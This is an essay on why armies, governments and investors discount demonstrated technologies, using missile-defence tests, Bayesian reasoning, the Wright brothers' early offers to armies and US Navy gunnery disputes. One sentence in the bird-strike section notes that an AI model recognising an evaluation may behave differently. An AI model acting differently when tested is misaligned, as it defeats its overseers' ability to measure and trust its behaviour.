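# Why decision makers discount demonstrated technological capabilities

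## What a demonstration shows and how it can be discounted

Inventors, engineers and researchers stage demonstrations to persuade others that a technology works. Armies, investors, regulators and governments have often watched working devices, or read credible reports of them, and then done little. Some missed something important, but others were right to wait, because a device that works once under prepared conditions may fail elsewhere.

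On 2 October 1999 an American interceptor launched from Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, hit a dummy warhead launched from California, some 7,500 kilometres away. The test was for a system to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Two further attempts failed in 2000, and that September President Clinton put off the decision to deploy the system, saying he did not have "enough confidence in the technology". Evidence in Spinardi's (2008) *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* suggests that three hits would hardly have justified deployment either. The targets carried beacons or satellite-positioning transmitters, because no suitable radar could follow the early part of their flight. The decoy balloon's infrared signature was nothing like a warhead's. The Pentagon's test director, Philip Coyle, told Congress that even an unbroken run of successes at that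 stage could not have supported full deployment.

The intercept was a *demonstration*, a performance, test or documented result offered as evidence that a technology can do something. Clinton was the *decision maker*, a term that covers any person or body able to buy, fund, regulate or defend against the technology. *Discounting* a demonstration means giving it less weight, in belief or in action, than its face value suggests. Clinton had good grounds for doing so. Discounting is *unwarranted* only when it goes further than the evidence available at the time justified. In a *false alarm*, the opposite mistake, a demonstration or warning persuades people of a capability or danger that does not exist.

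### Seeing a demonstration and hearing about one

A decision maker who witnesses a demonstration has to trust that it was staged honestly. Someone who only receives a report of it also has to trust the reporter, so one would expect witnesses to be more convinced.

People can watch a demonstration and still misjudge what it shows. In *The Golem at Large*, the sociologists Collins and Pinch apply the saying "distance lends enchantment" to technical disputes, which look simple from far off, while people with direct experience are frequently the least sure who is right. Their main case is the Patriot, the American missile used against Iraqi Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1991. As MacKenzie (1996) recalls in *Knowing Machines*, television showed film of the launches every night. Early reports gave the Patriot a success rate of 100 per cent. After US government agencies investigated further,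 the figure had fallen by April 1992 to one Scud in Saudi Arabia and perhaps one in Israel. This counts only the Scuds that investigators could be confident a Patriot had destroyed, so the true total may be higher. Still, television viewers had taken film of launches as evidence of interceptions.

Donald MacKenzie, also a sociologist, had already found something similar among people who dealt with nuclear missiles, which he drew as a curve called the "certainty trough". The people closest to the tests had many doubts, while those who relied on the results at one remove had few. Doubt was highest among people hostile to missiles, such as supporters of bomber aircraft. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post from a university discussion group, objects that the curve mixes closeness to the tests with political allegiance. The objection seems right,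 and it matters when weighing a doubter's opinion, because an engineer who distrusts her own test probably knows something about the test, whereas a presidential candidate who distrusts it, as Barry Goldwater did in 1964, may mainly prefer bombers.

### Four forms of discounting

People who discount a demonstration may be doing quite different things.

- *Doubting the result* is believing that the thing shown did not happen, or that someone faked or exaggerated it. A dinner guest watches a magician bend a spoon and decides that the spoon was soft to begin with.
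- *Doubting the transfer* is accepting the result but denying that it would hold outside the test. A mother sees her son drive faultlessly round an empty car park and still keeps him off the motorway.
- *Doubting the trend* is accepting today's capability but denying that it will soon improve, spread or matter. A taxi driver agrees that a new app finds passengers, and expects that only a few students will ever bother with it.
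- *Belief without action* is accepting the capability and its importance but not responding, because of cost, interest, authority or lack of an option. A tenant believes the surveyor who says that the roof will leak, and has no right to mend it.

Each form calls for a different answer. Making the test more realistic would not address the tenant's reason for discounting it, and making it more honest would not address the taxi driver's. Even doubt about the result, which seems the easiest form to settle, can persist after more testing. Collins and Pinch describe an "experimenter's regress", in which people can't tell whether a test was run properly unless they already know the right outcome, which the test was supposed to establish. An inventor can therefore blame the test when a device fails, and a critic can blame it when the device passes.

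### Why critics can always attack a test

The sociology of testing, which owes much to MacKenzie and to Trevor Pinch, studies doubt about whether results transfer from a test to actual use. Most tests only simulate use, so the crucial question, according to Collins and Pinch (quoted in the university course notes *The Naked Launch*), is "how similar is the test to the actual use?" The test cannot settle this, so somebody has to judge that the two are alike in the ways that matter. Any two situations differ in countless ways, so a critic can always find a difference. The defender must then argue that the difference is harmless, usually by relying on another test or assumption, which the critic can challenge in turn. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance.

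Bird-strike tests of jet engines show how people can dispute whether a test resembles real use. Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approves a new engine, engineers run it at full climbing speed and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. They fire a single four-pound bird, or an eight-pound bird for the largest engines, then volleys of eight and sixteen smaller birds. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes the complaints about this test. The rules specify the birds' weight but not their species, so a chicken may be used in place of a denser cormorant. Flocks can be far larger than sixteen; one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway at Dallas. The cannon fires at 200 knots, while aircraft at low altitude may fly at 250 or more. The FAA answers that a faster bird would make the test milder, which the Airline Pilots Association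 calls an unproven assumption. The dispute is unresolved because both sides rely on claims that nobody has tested. In AI, the tested system can itself make the test less like real use, since a model that recognises an evaluation may behave differently as a result. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examines this problem.

The problem of relevance does not stop people from trusting bridges. As the historian Edward Constant put it, in a line Downer (2017) quotes in *The Aviation Paradox*, "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer accepts this for ordinary engineering but says the problem becomes serious when the claim is extreme. Regulators commonly want a critical aircraft part to run for a billion hours, on average, before it fails. A single test long enough to show that would last more than 114,000 years. The physicist Richard Feynman made a related point in an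 appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. If the chance of failure really were one in 100,000, engineers would see only a string of perfect flights, from which they could learn little except that failure was rarer than about one in that many flights.

The weight of a similarity objection depends on the claim. One success shows that something can happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it will. A missile shield has to work nearly every time, so a single hit over the Pacific proved little. One success is enough to worry the owner of a safe, however, because a burglar has to open it only once. The objection also has to name a specific difference between the test and real use and explain why it should change the outcome, since every test differs from use in some way. One such objection is that the decoys in a missile test looked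 unlike warheads and that an enemy would choose better ones.

Decision makers also have reason to be careful because the people who stage demonstrations need them to succeed. Spinardi applies Harry Collins's term "public experiment" to missile defence. The flight tests had to both inform the engineers and impress Congress, and these aims conflicted. After the system went into service and several tests failed, its managers moved to easier tests. This is why *independent evaluation*, a test by a body that does not benefit from the result, is valuable.

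### How much one demonstration should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on these doubts. Suppose that 1% of the devices that inventors bring forward really work. A real device passes its demonstration 90% of the time. A false one appears to pass 5% of the time, through luck, error or fraud. The chance that a device which has passed is real is then

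(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

Of 10,000 devices, 100 are real, and 90 of those pass. The other 9,900 are false, but 495 of them appear to pass. An observer who has watched a success is therefore looking at one of 585 devices, of which only 90 work, and is right to believe that the device is probably false.

The figures in the table follow from the same formula.

| Share of devices that are real | Real devices that pass | False devices that appear to pass | Chance that a device which passes is real |
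|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |

Perfecting the device so that it never fails in a demonstration raises an observer's confidence that it is real by two percentage points, while making the demonstration ten times harder to fake raises it by fifty. The last row shows how two sensible people can disagree after watching the same successful demonstration. If one initially thought that such devices work one time in a hundred and the other thought one time in ten, the first still thinks the device is probably false, while the second thinks it is probably real.

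A second demonstration helps only if it is not open to the same error as the first. A second success with its own independent 5% chance of a false pass raises the probability from 15% to about 77%, but one open to the same trick as the first may leave it at 15%. Hearing of a success secondhand weakens the evidence, because the report may be false. Suppose the decision maker hears of a success on the strict test, with its 0.5% chance of a false pass, from someone who reports one in twenty failures as a success. The probability is then about 14% instead of 65%, slightly lower than after seeing a success on the loose test in person. In experiments, people often revise their beliefs by more or less than the rule requires, but the rule is still the standard for judging whether a doubt is excessive.

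### When to act on a claim that is probably false

A person who believes an event has a 15% chance of happening still has to decide whether to act. Weather forecasters have long used a simple model for this decision, which *predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. A person who faces a possible loss L can pay a cost C to protect against it. Protection is worth its cost, on average, when the probability of the event exceeds C divided by L.

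Suppose that ignoring a real capability would lead to a loss of 100, and that a precaution costing 10 would prevent it. The precaution is worth buying if the probability that the capability is real is above 10%. Before the demonstration, the decision maker put that probability at 1%, so the expected loss from doing nothing was 1 and the precaution was not worth buying. The demonstration raises the probability to 15% and the expected loss to 15. The decision maker should now buy the precaution, even though they still think the claim is probably false.

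CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, uses the cheaper of always acting and never acting as its baseline. For the 10,000 devices, always acting costs 100,000 and never acting costs 10,000, so never acting is the baseline. Acting only on the devices that pass costs 6,850, made up of 5,850 in precautions and 1,000 for the ten real devices that failed on the day. This is almost a third less than the baseline. However, about 85 of every 100 precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary, so an official who follows the rule exactly will look gullible most of the times they act.

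The model assumes that the precaution works completely. If it prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 20%, and the 15% claim no longer justifies the expense. The model also assumes that whoever pays for the precaution would bear the loss. An agency that would pay the full 10 but suffer only 5 of the 100 saves money by doing nothing, even if it is certain that the danger is real, so it can fail to act without making an error of judgement.

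Decision makers can sometimes choose a response between full precaution and none, such as further testing. *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence* (Spinardi, 2009) describes how, in the 1970s, the US Army told John Walsh, the official whose approval it needed, that an interceptor could strike a warhead directly. Walsh was sceptical, because earlier interceptors had needed nuclear explosives with a lethal radius of about a mile, but he eventually authorised a series of flight tests. The first three missed, and the fourth, in June 1984, was a complete success. When a claim is doubtful and the stakes are high, a better test is often the cheapest action available. Some AI developers and governments instead decide their response in advance by setting a *capability threshold*, a level of AI ability at which they have said they will take stated precautions.

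### Why famous cases mislead

Most arguments that decision makers are too sceptical rest on stories that are well known because the doubters were wrong. If an official dismisses all 585 of the devices that passed, the official is wrong about 90 and right about 495. Historians will write about some of the 90 but hardly ever about a worthless device that was turned away, so their readers will conclude that doubt is nearly always a mistake, when in this example it was correct in 85% of cases. Notorious frauds create the opposite bias, since people remember them because the believers were wrong. Collins and Pinch call their own disputed cases "a statistically unrepresentative sample" of science and technology.

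Some mistaken doubts also go unnoticed. MacKenzie points out that technologies improve as people adopt them, because use brings experience and money for research, while their rivals stagnate, so a technology may be the best because it won. A sound device that nobody bought may therefore look, decades later, as if it deserved to fail, and nobody will count its rejection as a mistake. The famous cases thus overstate the frequency of mistaken doubt in one way and understate it in another, and nobody can tell from the cases alone which effect is larger.

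Historical cases can show how a particular refusal came about if the historian considers only what the decision maker knew at the time. Estimating how often refused proposals later work would take different evidence, such as a record of every proposal that one war ministry or investment fund received over several years, which ones its officials refused, and which of those later worked.

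## The Wright brothers and the armies that did not buy, 1905 to 1908

Letters between Wilbur and Orville Wright and the US War Department survive, which makes it unusually easy to judge this case by what officials knew at the time. The Wrights made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. On 17 December 1903, at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, they made the first powered and controlled aeroplane flights, and over the next two years they improved their machine at a borrowed cow pasture outside Dayton. The letters support about half of the most common account, in which the brothers offered the Army a working aeroplane and the Army ignored it.

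### Two offers and one stock reply

On 18 January 1905 the Wright brothers wrote to their congressman, Robert Nevin. They reported 105 flights in 1904, including two five-minute flights in which they circled the field for about three miles. They suggested that the machine could scout and carry messages in war, and offered the government either finished machines at a contract price or all their data with a licence to build. Nevin forwarded the letter to William Howard Taft, the Secretary of War. In a covering note, he admitted that he had paid the brothers little attention until people who had seen the experiments convinced him. He asked that an officer let them demonstrate their machine, at no real expense to the government. Southern Methodist University has transcribed the exchange.

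Three days later the Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which judged such proposals for the Army, turned the brothers down. Its president, General Gillespie, explained that many inventors had asked for money to develop flying machines and that the Board would give none. Inventors first had to bring a device to "the stage of practical operation" at their own expense. The brothers' letter had opened by describing a machine "of a type fitted for practical use", but Gillespie said it appeared from the letter that their machine had not reached that stage.

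Octave Chanute, an engineer and glider pioneer who advised the brothers, was baffled and asked whether some mistaken statement had gone to Washington with the letter (*Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, 1905). Nevin's note rules that out. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1905) gives a likelier cause. Nevin had promised to see Taft in person and arrange a meeting, but he fell ill and had to hand the letter over. It therefore reached the Board as one more inventor's letter. Officials took it for the work of a crank, according to *The First Airplane Offer* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002).

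The brothers tried again on 9 October, proposing a contract under which the Army would accept a machine only after trial flights, including one of at least 25 miles. Four days earlier they had flown 24 miles in 38 minutes, but the letter, as printed in Kelly's *The Wright Brothers* (1943), does not mention it. (Orville authorised the biography and corrected the manuscript, so it favours the brothers.) General Bates, the Board's new president, opened his reply with the same paragraph about financial assistance, then asked for a price, a delivery date and drawings detailed enough to show whether the machine was practicable. The brothers replied that they wanted no assistance and asked what the machine would have to do to pass. On 24 October the Board declined to set any requirements until somebody had shown "by actual operation" that a machine could fly level and carry an operator.

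The Board doubted the result, although it seems to have hardly considered the evidence. Gillespie and Bates replied as though the brothers had asked for money, which they had not.

### Langley's failure and the odds facing the Board

The government had recently paid for an aeroplane that did not fly. Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-driven model for three-quarters of a mile in 1896, and two years later the War Department gave him about $50,000 to build a version that could carry a man. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome* reports that on 7 October 1903 Langley's assistant, Charles Manly, tried to take off from a houseboat on the Potomac, but the machine apparently caught on its catapult and fell into the river. A second attempt failed on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew at Kitty Hawk. Newspapers jeered,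 and congressmen complained of the waste. Langley blamed the launching gear, but the Army refused him a further $25,000. In its final report, quoted in *Rebuilding a Reputation*, the Army predicted that a useful machine would still need "years of constant work and study by experts".

Thirteen months after Langley's second failure, the Wrights, two bicycle makers, wrote to say that they had succeeded. Langley's failure was probably a large part of why the Board insisted on paying nothing for development. *Scientific American* cited it against the Wrights in 1906, as did an aeronautical magazine in 1908. It was fair evidence that flight was hard and that an eminent man with a successful model could be wrong about the full-sized machine. It was weaker evidence against the Wrights, because Langley was predicting a flight, while they were reporting flights their neighbours had watched.

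The Board also had reason to expect most such letters to be worthless. When the Army advertised for an aeroplane in December 1907, it received 41 proposals, by Kelly's count, and only one came from people who could fly. If the proportion was similar in 1905, the Board was right not to buy on the basis of a letter alone. Its failure to make enquiries is harder to excuse. If sending an officer by train to question an inventor's neighbours cost $100, visiting all 41 bidders would have cost $4,100, about a sixth of what the Army later agreed to pay for one Wright machine.

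Frank Lahm, an American balloonist living in Paris, read about the Wrights' flights at the end of November 1905 and cabled his family in Ohio to check them. His brother-in-law, Henry Weaver, who made cash carriers for department stores, spent Sunday 3 December in Dayton. He met a druggist, a banker's family and a farmer, Amos Stauffer, who had been cutting corn beside the field on 5 October and told him that "the durned thing was still going round". Weaver cabled Paris that he had completely verified the claims. The Board could have learned as much in a day, so it was wrong to discount the claims without looking into them, though not wrong to refuse to buy.

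### The argument from the newspapers' silence

Many people doubted the flights because American newspapers had hardly reported them. When Lahm read Weaver's findings to the Aéro Club de France on 29 December, most members concluded that Weaver was sincere but had been fooled. One member could not believe that every journalist in America had missed such a story. Two weeks later, *Scientific American* likewise argued in *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* that the American reporter, who "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face", would not have overlooked such experiments near a fairly large town. The editor also thought that the brothers would surely have gone to their own government before the French, but they had already gone to it twice.

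The argument works only if reporters look into what they hear, and in Dayton they mostly did not. Passengers on the trams that passed the field used to call at the *Daily News* to ask why it printed nothing about the flights. "We just didn't believe it," its former city editor, Dan Kumler, told Kelly in 1940. Luther Beard, managing editor of the *Journal*, heard from Orville about a flight of nearly five minutes and thought it too trivial to print. Editors elsewhere then took the Dayton papers' silence as evidence against the flights, although it came from the same disbelief as their own. An eyewitness account had appeared in a beekeepers' magazine in January 1905. The magazine's publisher, A. I. Root, sent the account to *Scientific American*, whose editor ignored it.

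In March 1906 the brothers gave the Aero Club of America the names of 17 witnesses. *Scientific American* sent all 17 a list of questions and received 11 replies, which it reported on 7 April in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906). The witnesses differed on details such as the aeroplane's speed, according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, but they convinced the editor that the flights had happened. The brothers had picked the witnesses themselves, but a hoax would have required 11 of them to lie to a national magazine, and the list included a bank president and an assistant city auditor. The magazine could have made this enquiry in January, although it would have been harder then because the brothers had given out only a few names before March.

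### No flight before a contract

By the time *Scientific American* changed its mind, nobody could have watched the aeroplane fly because the brothers had stopped flying it. They stopped soon after the *Daily News* finally ran a story, on 5 October 1905, about sensational daily flights. They made one short flight on 16 October, took the machine apart on 7 November and did not fly again until May 1908. They kept the machine from view deliberately. Wilbur Wright wrote to Chanute on 19 October 1905 that they had "never had any intention of showing the machine" before agreeing terms of purchase. If the Board had granted Nevin's request in January, the brothers might well have declined to fly. They were certainly unwilling to meet the condition it set in October.

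The Wrights were afraid of being copied. They did not receive their patent until May 1906, and enforcing it abroad would be difficult. In a letter to Chanute of 4 December 1905, Wilbur compared a demonstration to delivering part of the goods before settling the price. He also asked whether Langley's assistant Manly had worn a moustache around the beginning of October. A stranger with a camera had visited the field, and the Wrights' mechanic had noticed that he called every part of the machine by its right name. Orville later identified the visitor as Langley's former chief engineer.

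Instead of a demonstration, the brothers offered a contract under which the buyer would pay only if the machine met its terms. In March 1905 they proposed that Britain pay £500 for each mile of the longest trial flight, and nothing if no flight reached ten miles. A swindler would gain nothing from such a contract, so the offer was good evidence of honesty. It was weaker evidence of competence, since Langley had sincerely believed in his machine too. But Britain would pay only for success, so it did not need to know whether the brothers were mistaken.

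Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Failed* defends the military by arguing that officers understandably would not pay until they had seen the aeroplane, or at least a photograph. But the brothers did not ask for money in advance in their letters to Washington and London. The point about photographs is fairer. The brothers had pictures of the machine in flight, which they later showed to French visitors, but they mentioned neither pictures nor the names of witnesses in their letters to the Board.

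A better defence is that even a contract with no advance payment had drawbacks for the buyer. When the Army came to sign one in 1908, Taft explained that it could not legally do so unless it already had the money, so the money would have to sit idle until the trials. An official who signed also risked ridicule. German officials told the brothers in 1907 that the terms were fair, but according to Kelly they feared being laughed at as if they had ordered a perpetual motion machine. They still doubted that the aeroplane would fly as described, but they gave a verbal promise to buy it if it did, which was a low-risk way to allow for being wrong.

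### French officers who believed and a ministry that did not buy

The French War Ministry came closest to buying. In October 1905 the head of its aeronautical laboratory, Colonel Bertrand, refused to commit the government to a large sum for an invention that nobody had authenticated. Captain Ferdinand Ferber, who built gliders, kept negotiations going, and in late December Arnold Fordyce arrived in Dayton, saying he represented wealthy Frenchmen who wanted to give their country an aeroplane. Chanute suggested in a letter of 21 December 1905 that the ministry was using a private visitor to "save its face" in case the Wrights were bluffing. Kelly denies that Fordyce was the ministry's agent, but the ministry itself paid the first instalment when it fell due.

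The option that Fordyce signed set a price of one million francs, or $200,000. The buyer had to deposit 25,000 francs by 5 February 1906 and the rest by 5 April, and the brothers would keep the first deposit if the rest did not arrive. The ministry therefore paid 2.5% of the price for two months to investigate claims it only partly believed. France and Germany were in dispute over Morocco at the time, and a scouting aeroplane would have been valuable in a war.

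The ministry used the time to send a commission to Dayton in March. Its leading member, Commandant Bonel, had watched the French inventor Clément Ader's aeroplane fail and was sure that no machine heavier than air could fly. The brothers refused to give a demonstration, so the commission talked to witnesses and studied photographs. Bonel became its most enthusiastic member, and the commission cabled Paris to recommend the purchase. Kelly adds that the brothers' evident good character impressed the members most. That was a poor reason to believe them, since a capable fraud would seem honest too. The witnesses' accounts were much better evidence because the witnesses had nothing to sell.

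Officials in Paris now asked for more speed, more carrying capacity and a height of 1,000 feet (the National Park Service gives 600). The brothers had never flown much above 100 feet. Orville Wright had already written to Fordyce on 30 January 1906 that carrying two men to 300 metres would need a modified design and a stronger engine, and had asked two million francs for it. The officials reasonably doubted that the machine's performance in Ohio would carry over to war, because flights at treetop height had not shown that it could scout over an army whose soldiers would shoot at it.

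The option lapsed on 5 April, and two days later a conference at Algeciras in Spain settled the Morocco dispute. Kelly believes that the war chiefs never quite accepted that the aeroplane existed. However, the National Park Service records that they asked to extend their exclusive option by a year, which they would be unlikely to do if they suspected a hoax. The ministry seems to have thought the machine was probably real, but no longer needed it enough to pay a million francs. The brothers refused the extension and kept the 25,000 francs. When talks resumed in 1907, one influential Frenchman demanded 250,000 francs for himself, and the talks ended without a sale.

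### Britain and the price

The British had shown interest first. Lieutenant Colonel Capper, from the army's aeronautical works, visited Dayton in autumn 1904 and asked for a proposal before the brothers had written to Washington. A year later the British military attaché, Colonel Foster, asked to see a flight. The brothers offered him witnesses instead, but he replied that the War Office already had many descriptions from people who were supposed to have seen flights, and wanted him to see one for himself. At this stage the British doubted the reported flights, or at least did not trust testimony about them.

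Foster's successor, Count Gleichen, came to Dayton in August 1906. By then the brothers were asking $100,000 for a machine and training, and another $100,000 for the data needed to build more. Gleichen was impressed but thought the price exorbitant, and in December the War Office declined, preferring to spend the money on its own research. Like the French ministry, it now believed in the machine but still did not buy it. The Wrights came to suspect that the War Office had only ever wanted to monitor its rivals, because aeroplanes would make an island less safe.

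The British had a reasonable case for not buying, since the high price made sense only if the Wrights' invention stayed secret. Wilbur assured Chanute in late 1906 that nobody else would build a practical aeroplane within five years. But in January 1908 Henri Farman won a prize in France for flying a one-kilometre circle. His machine was far inferior to the Wrights', but their monopoly clearly would not last.

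### The contract of 1908 and the end of disbelief

In Washington doubt gave way to stubbornness. In mid-1906 Godfrey Cabot, a relative of Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, showed the Board's latest president, General Crozier, the Aero Club's bulletin on the 24-mile flight. Crozier said he would welcome a proposal and might send someone to Dayton. He sent nobody, and the brothers, twice rebuffed, would not write first. That November Crozier told reporters that the Wrights had the government's offer, but the Board's last letter to them was its refusal a year earlier. The brothers planned to break the deadlock by flying unannounced over a naval review in Virginia in April 1907, in front of President Roosevelt, but they damaged their equipment in tests on the river at Dayton, and then a dam broke. In May a note from Roosevelt's office prompted the Board to write at last. The brothers asked for $100,000,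 and the Board replied that it could not provide that much without Congress. By then the Board probably believed in the aeroplane, but pride and then lack of money kept it from acting.

Several things changed in late 1907. Lahm's son Frank, an army lieutenant who had met the Wrights in Paris and believed in them, joined the Signal Corps in Washington. The brothers cut their price to $25,000. French aviators were making short public flights, which *Invention & Technology* suggests led officials to take the Wrights' claims more seriously. The evidence does not show which of these changes mattered most. On 23 December the Signal Corps advertised for an aeroplane that could carry two men for an hour and average forty miles an hour over a ten-mile course. The New York *Globe* objected that nobody had built anything approaching such a machine.

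Bidders had to deposit 10% of their price, which alone cut the 41 proposals to three. One of the three bidders soon asked for his deposit back. Another, Augustus Herring, had underbid the Wrights and then went to Dayton to suggest that they build the machine for him. Roosevelt promised money from an emergency fund so that the Army could legally accept all three bids, and the Army accepted the Wrights' on 8 February 1908, still without having seen them fly. Its terms, with no payment before a successful trial, were essentially those the Board had declined to discuss in 1905, though waiting had brought the price down by three-quarters since the previous summer.

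In April the brothers returned to Kitty Hawk to practise. Before they had left the ground, newspapers printed a false story that one of them had flown ten miles out over the ocean. Days later a freelance reporter offered the Cleveland *Leader* a true account of a 1,000-foot flight, and its editor told him to "cut out the wild-cat stuff". Other correspondents watched from the woods and filed long reports, which many readers still did not believe.

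Wilbur flew in public for the first time on 8 August 1908, at a racecourse near Le Mans. Ernest Archdeacon, a leading member of the Aéro Club, was in the grandstand telling the people around him what was wrong with the Wrights' design. The flight lasted 1 minute 45 seconds, less than a twentieth as long as the one Stauffer had watched from his cornfield. But Wilbur banked and circled with a control that no French pilot had matched. Edouard Surcouf, a balloonist who had been among the doubters, rushed up and called the doubters' disbelief the greatest error of the century. Louis Blériot, who built and flew his own aeroplanes, conceded that the Wright machine was better.

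People who only read about the flight took longer to be convinced. The *New York Times* did not mention it the next day. Orville began the Army's trials at Fort Myer, outside Washington, on 3 September, when Wilbur had been flying in France for almost four weeks. Even so, Roosevelt's son Theodore remembered the crowd's gasp as one "of complete surprise". Within a week Orville was staying up for more than an hour. On 17 September a propeller blade cracked and the machine crashed, badly injuring him and killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The Fort Myer flights reached the front pages only after the crash, and Kelly dates the end of American disbelief to these trials. Orville completed them in 1909.

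## Two disputed US Navy tests: aimed gunfire around 1900 and the bombing of battleships in 1921

The Wright brothers would not fly until somebody signed a contract, so officials had no test to argue about. In two disputes inside the American armed forces, officials had test results but disagreed about what they meant for war at sea. In the first, at the start of the twentieth century, naval engineers tested a new method of aiming guns. They tried it on dry land, where it is harder than on a ship, and declared it impossible. In the second, in July 1921, aircraft sank an anchored, unmanned German battleship, and the press hailed the end of the battleship.

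Every test leaves out some conditions of real use, so a critic has to work out which way the missing conditions would have changed the result. The gunfire test left out the ship's roll, which would have helped the gunners. The bombing test left out a crew, defending guns and movement, all of which would have helped the battleship.

### Aiming a gun on a rolling ship

Elting Morison's "Gunfire at Sea" (1950), the best-known account of the first dispute, describes how a naval gunner, or pointer, worked before 1898. He guessed the range, turned a small wheel to raise the barrel to the angle for that range, and left it there. He then looked through open sights, like those on a rifle, and pressed the firing button when the ship's roll brought them onto the target.

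The gun could therefore fire only as often as the ship rolled. Because a moment passed between deciding to press the firing button and pressing it, the pointer had to decide while his sights were still off the target. Each man had to learn his own delay through long practice. A few guns had telescopic sights, but these were fixed to the barrel, so the recoil drove the eyepiece into the pointer's eye. Pointers used them, if at all, only to estimate the range.

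On a rough day in 1898 Captain Percy Scott of the British cruiser *Scylla* noticed that one of his gun pointers was shooting much better than the others. Without realising it, the man was working his elevating wheel back and forth to cancel part of the ship's roll. Scott decided to train everyone to do the same. He changed the gears so that a pointer could raise and lower the barrel quickly, and mounted the telescope on a sleeve that stayed still when the barrel recoiled. For daily practice he fitted a small rifle inside the breech and hung a moving target in front of the muzzle. With this method, known as continuous-aim firing, his pointers could keep their sights on the target through the whole roll and fire as soon as the gun was loaded.

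In 1899 five ships of the American North Atlantic Squadron each fired for five minutes at an old lightship from 1,600 yards. Together they hit its sails twice. Morison reports that six years later one American gunner made fifteen hits in a minute at the same range, on a target 75 feet by 25. Comparing five ships with one exceptional gunner exaggerates the typical gain, so British figures for whole ships are better evidence. In November 1902 Marine Review (1902) printed a paper by an American officer, Albert Niblack, that gave partial results from that year's British gunnery contest. Seven ships had fired 867 shots from their six-inch guns and hit with 518, or nearly 60%. Scott's new ship, the *Terrible*, was about average, and two others hit with more than 70%, so the good shooting did not depend on having Scott aboard.

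American gunners had done far worse in the war with Spain in 1898. By Morison's count, they fired 9,500 shots and made 121 hits, or 1.3%. Niblack put the hit rate at the battle of Santiago at under 4%. Gunners always do worse in battle than in practice, but the lightship result suggests that the Americans shot poorly in practice too.

### Sims's reports and the test at the Navy Yard

William Sims, an American lieutenant serving in Chinese waters, met Scott in 1900 and learned the method from him. With Scott's help he altered the guns on his ship, which at the next target practice easily outshot every other ship in the Asiatic Fleet, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Sims, William S*. Over two years he sent 13 reports to Washington. In them he gave the scores of Scott's ships and later his own, described the equipment and training, and warned that standard American gear needed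 changes before it would work. The gear often turned too stiffly and slowly to follow a target, and the cross wires in the telescopes were thick enough to hide one.

Morison divides the official response into three stages. The first was silence. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the guns, and the Bureau of Navigation filed the reports and forgot them, and some were half eaten by cockroaches. Sims then wrote more rudely, so that the reports would be "dangerous documents to leave neglected in the files", and sent copies to other officers. This prompted the second stage, rebuttal, in which the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance argued that American equipment was about as good as British, so any fault lay with the gunners, whom their ships' officers were responsible for training. He also argued that continuous-aim firing was impossible, because five men working the elevating gear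 of a six-inch gun in a Bureau test could not supply enough power to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. In the third stage, officials called Sims an egotist and accused him of falsifying evidence.

The Bureau had run this experiment on solid ground at the Washington Navy Yard, where the five men had to start a heavy barrel turning, stop it and swing it back again. The test therefore measured an effort that pointers at sea did not have to make. When a ship rolls, a barrel balanced on its pivots tends to keep pointing where it was while the ship turns around it, because by Newton's first law a body keeps its state of motion until a force changes it. The pointer only has to overcome friction and wind the gear fast enough to keep up with the ship.

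Morison does not say whether the Bureau had changed the gears as Scott had. If it used standard gears, the experiment was unfair in a second way, because Sims had said all along that many of them were unsuitable.

Even without knowing any of this, the chief of the Bureau should have doubted his own result. His experiment showed only that one arrangement did not work, which is weak evidence that none would, and some British and American ships were using the method while he was writing. To maintain that it was impossible, he had to suppose that their scores were false. Some disbelief was reasonable when a lieutenant 8,000 miles away first reported such an improvement, but much less so after a year of reports from two navies, especially when the Bureau could have tested an altered gun on a ship at sea.

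Sims finally broke Navy rules and wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in late 1902 to run target practice. According to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia entry *Sims, William Sowden*, Roosevelt gave him the chance to prove that the method worked rather than rebuking him for insubordination. Like the Army's contract with the Wrights, this was a sensible way to act on a disputed claim. If Sims was wrong, the Navy would lose little, and the scores would soon show it. Sims kept the job for the remaining six years of Roosevelt's presidency.

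### Officers who agreed with Sims, and some better objections

Morison describes Sims as fighting almost alone against nearly everyone who ran the Navy. But parts of the Navy had begun to change before Sims's reports could have had much effect. Commander Leary (1921), in *Gunnery and Turret Design*, records that in March 1900 the captain of the *Amphitrite*, a training ship, recommended a uniform system of gunnery instruction. That September the Bureau of Navigation, one of the two offices that supposedly ignored Sims, issued a general order based on the captain's recommendations. Leary calls the order "the first real start on systematic gunnery training". In 1901 the Navy made Niblack its inspector of target practice, a year before Sims took over that work. Niblack warned in his paper that the guns and methods of 1898 now invited "disastrous and bitter defeat". Blackley (2023), in *Laying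 the Groundwork for Sims*, calls Niblack a driving force behind the Navy's modernisation, though people mostly remember Sims for it.

Washington was therefore less united than Morison suggests. The claim of impossibility came from the Bureau of Ordnance, whose staff had designed the gear Sims was criticising. Morison thinks their role in designing it contributed to the resistance, as did the recent victory over Spain, but he attributes most of the resistance to officers protecting their way of life. He also accepts that some of the disbelief was sincere.

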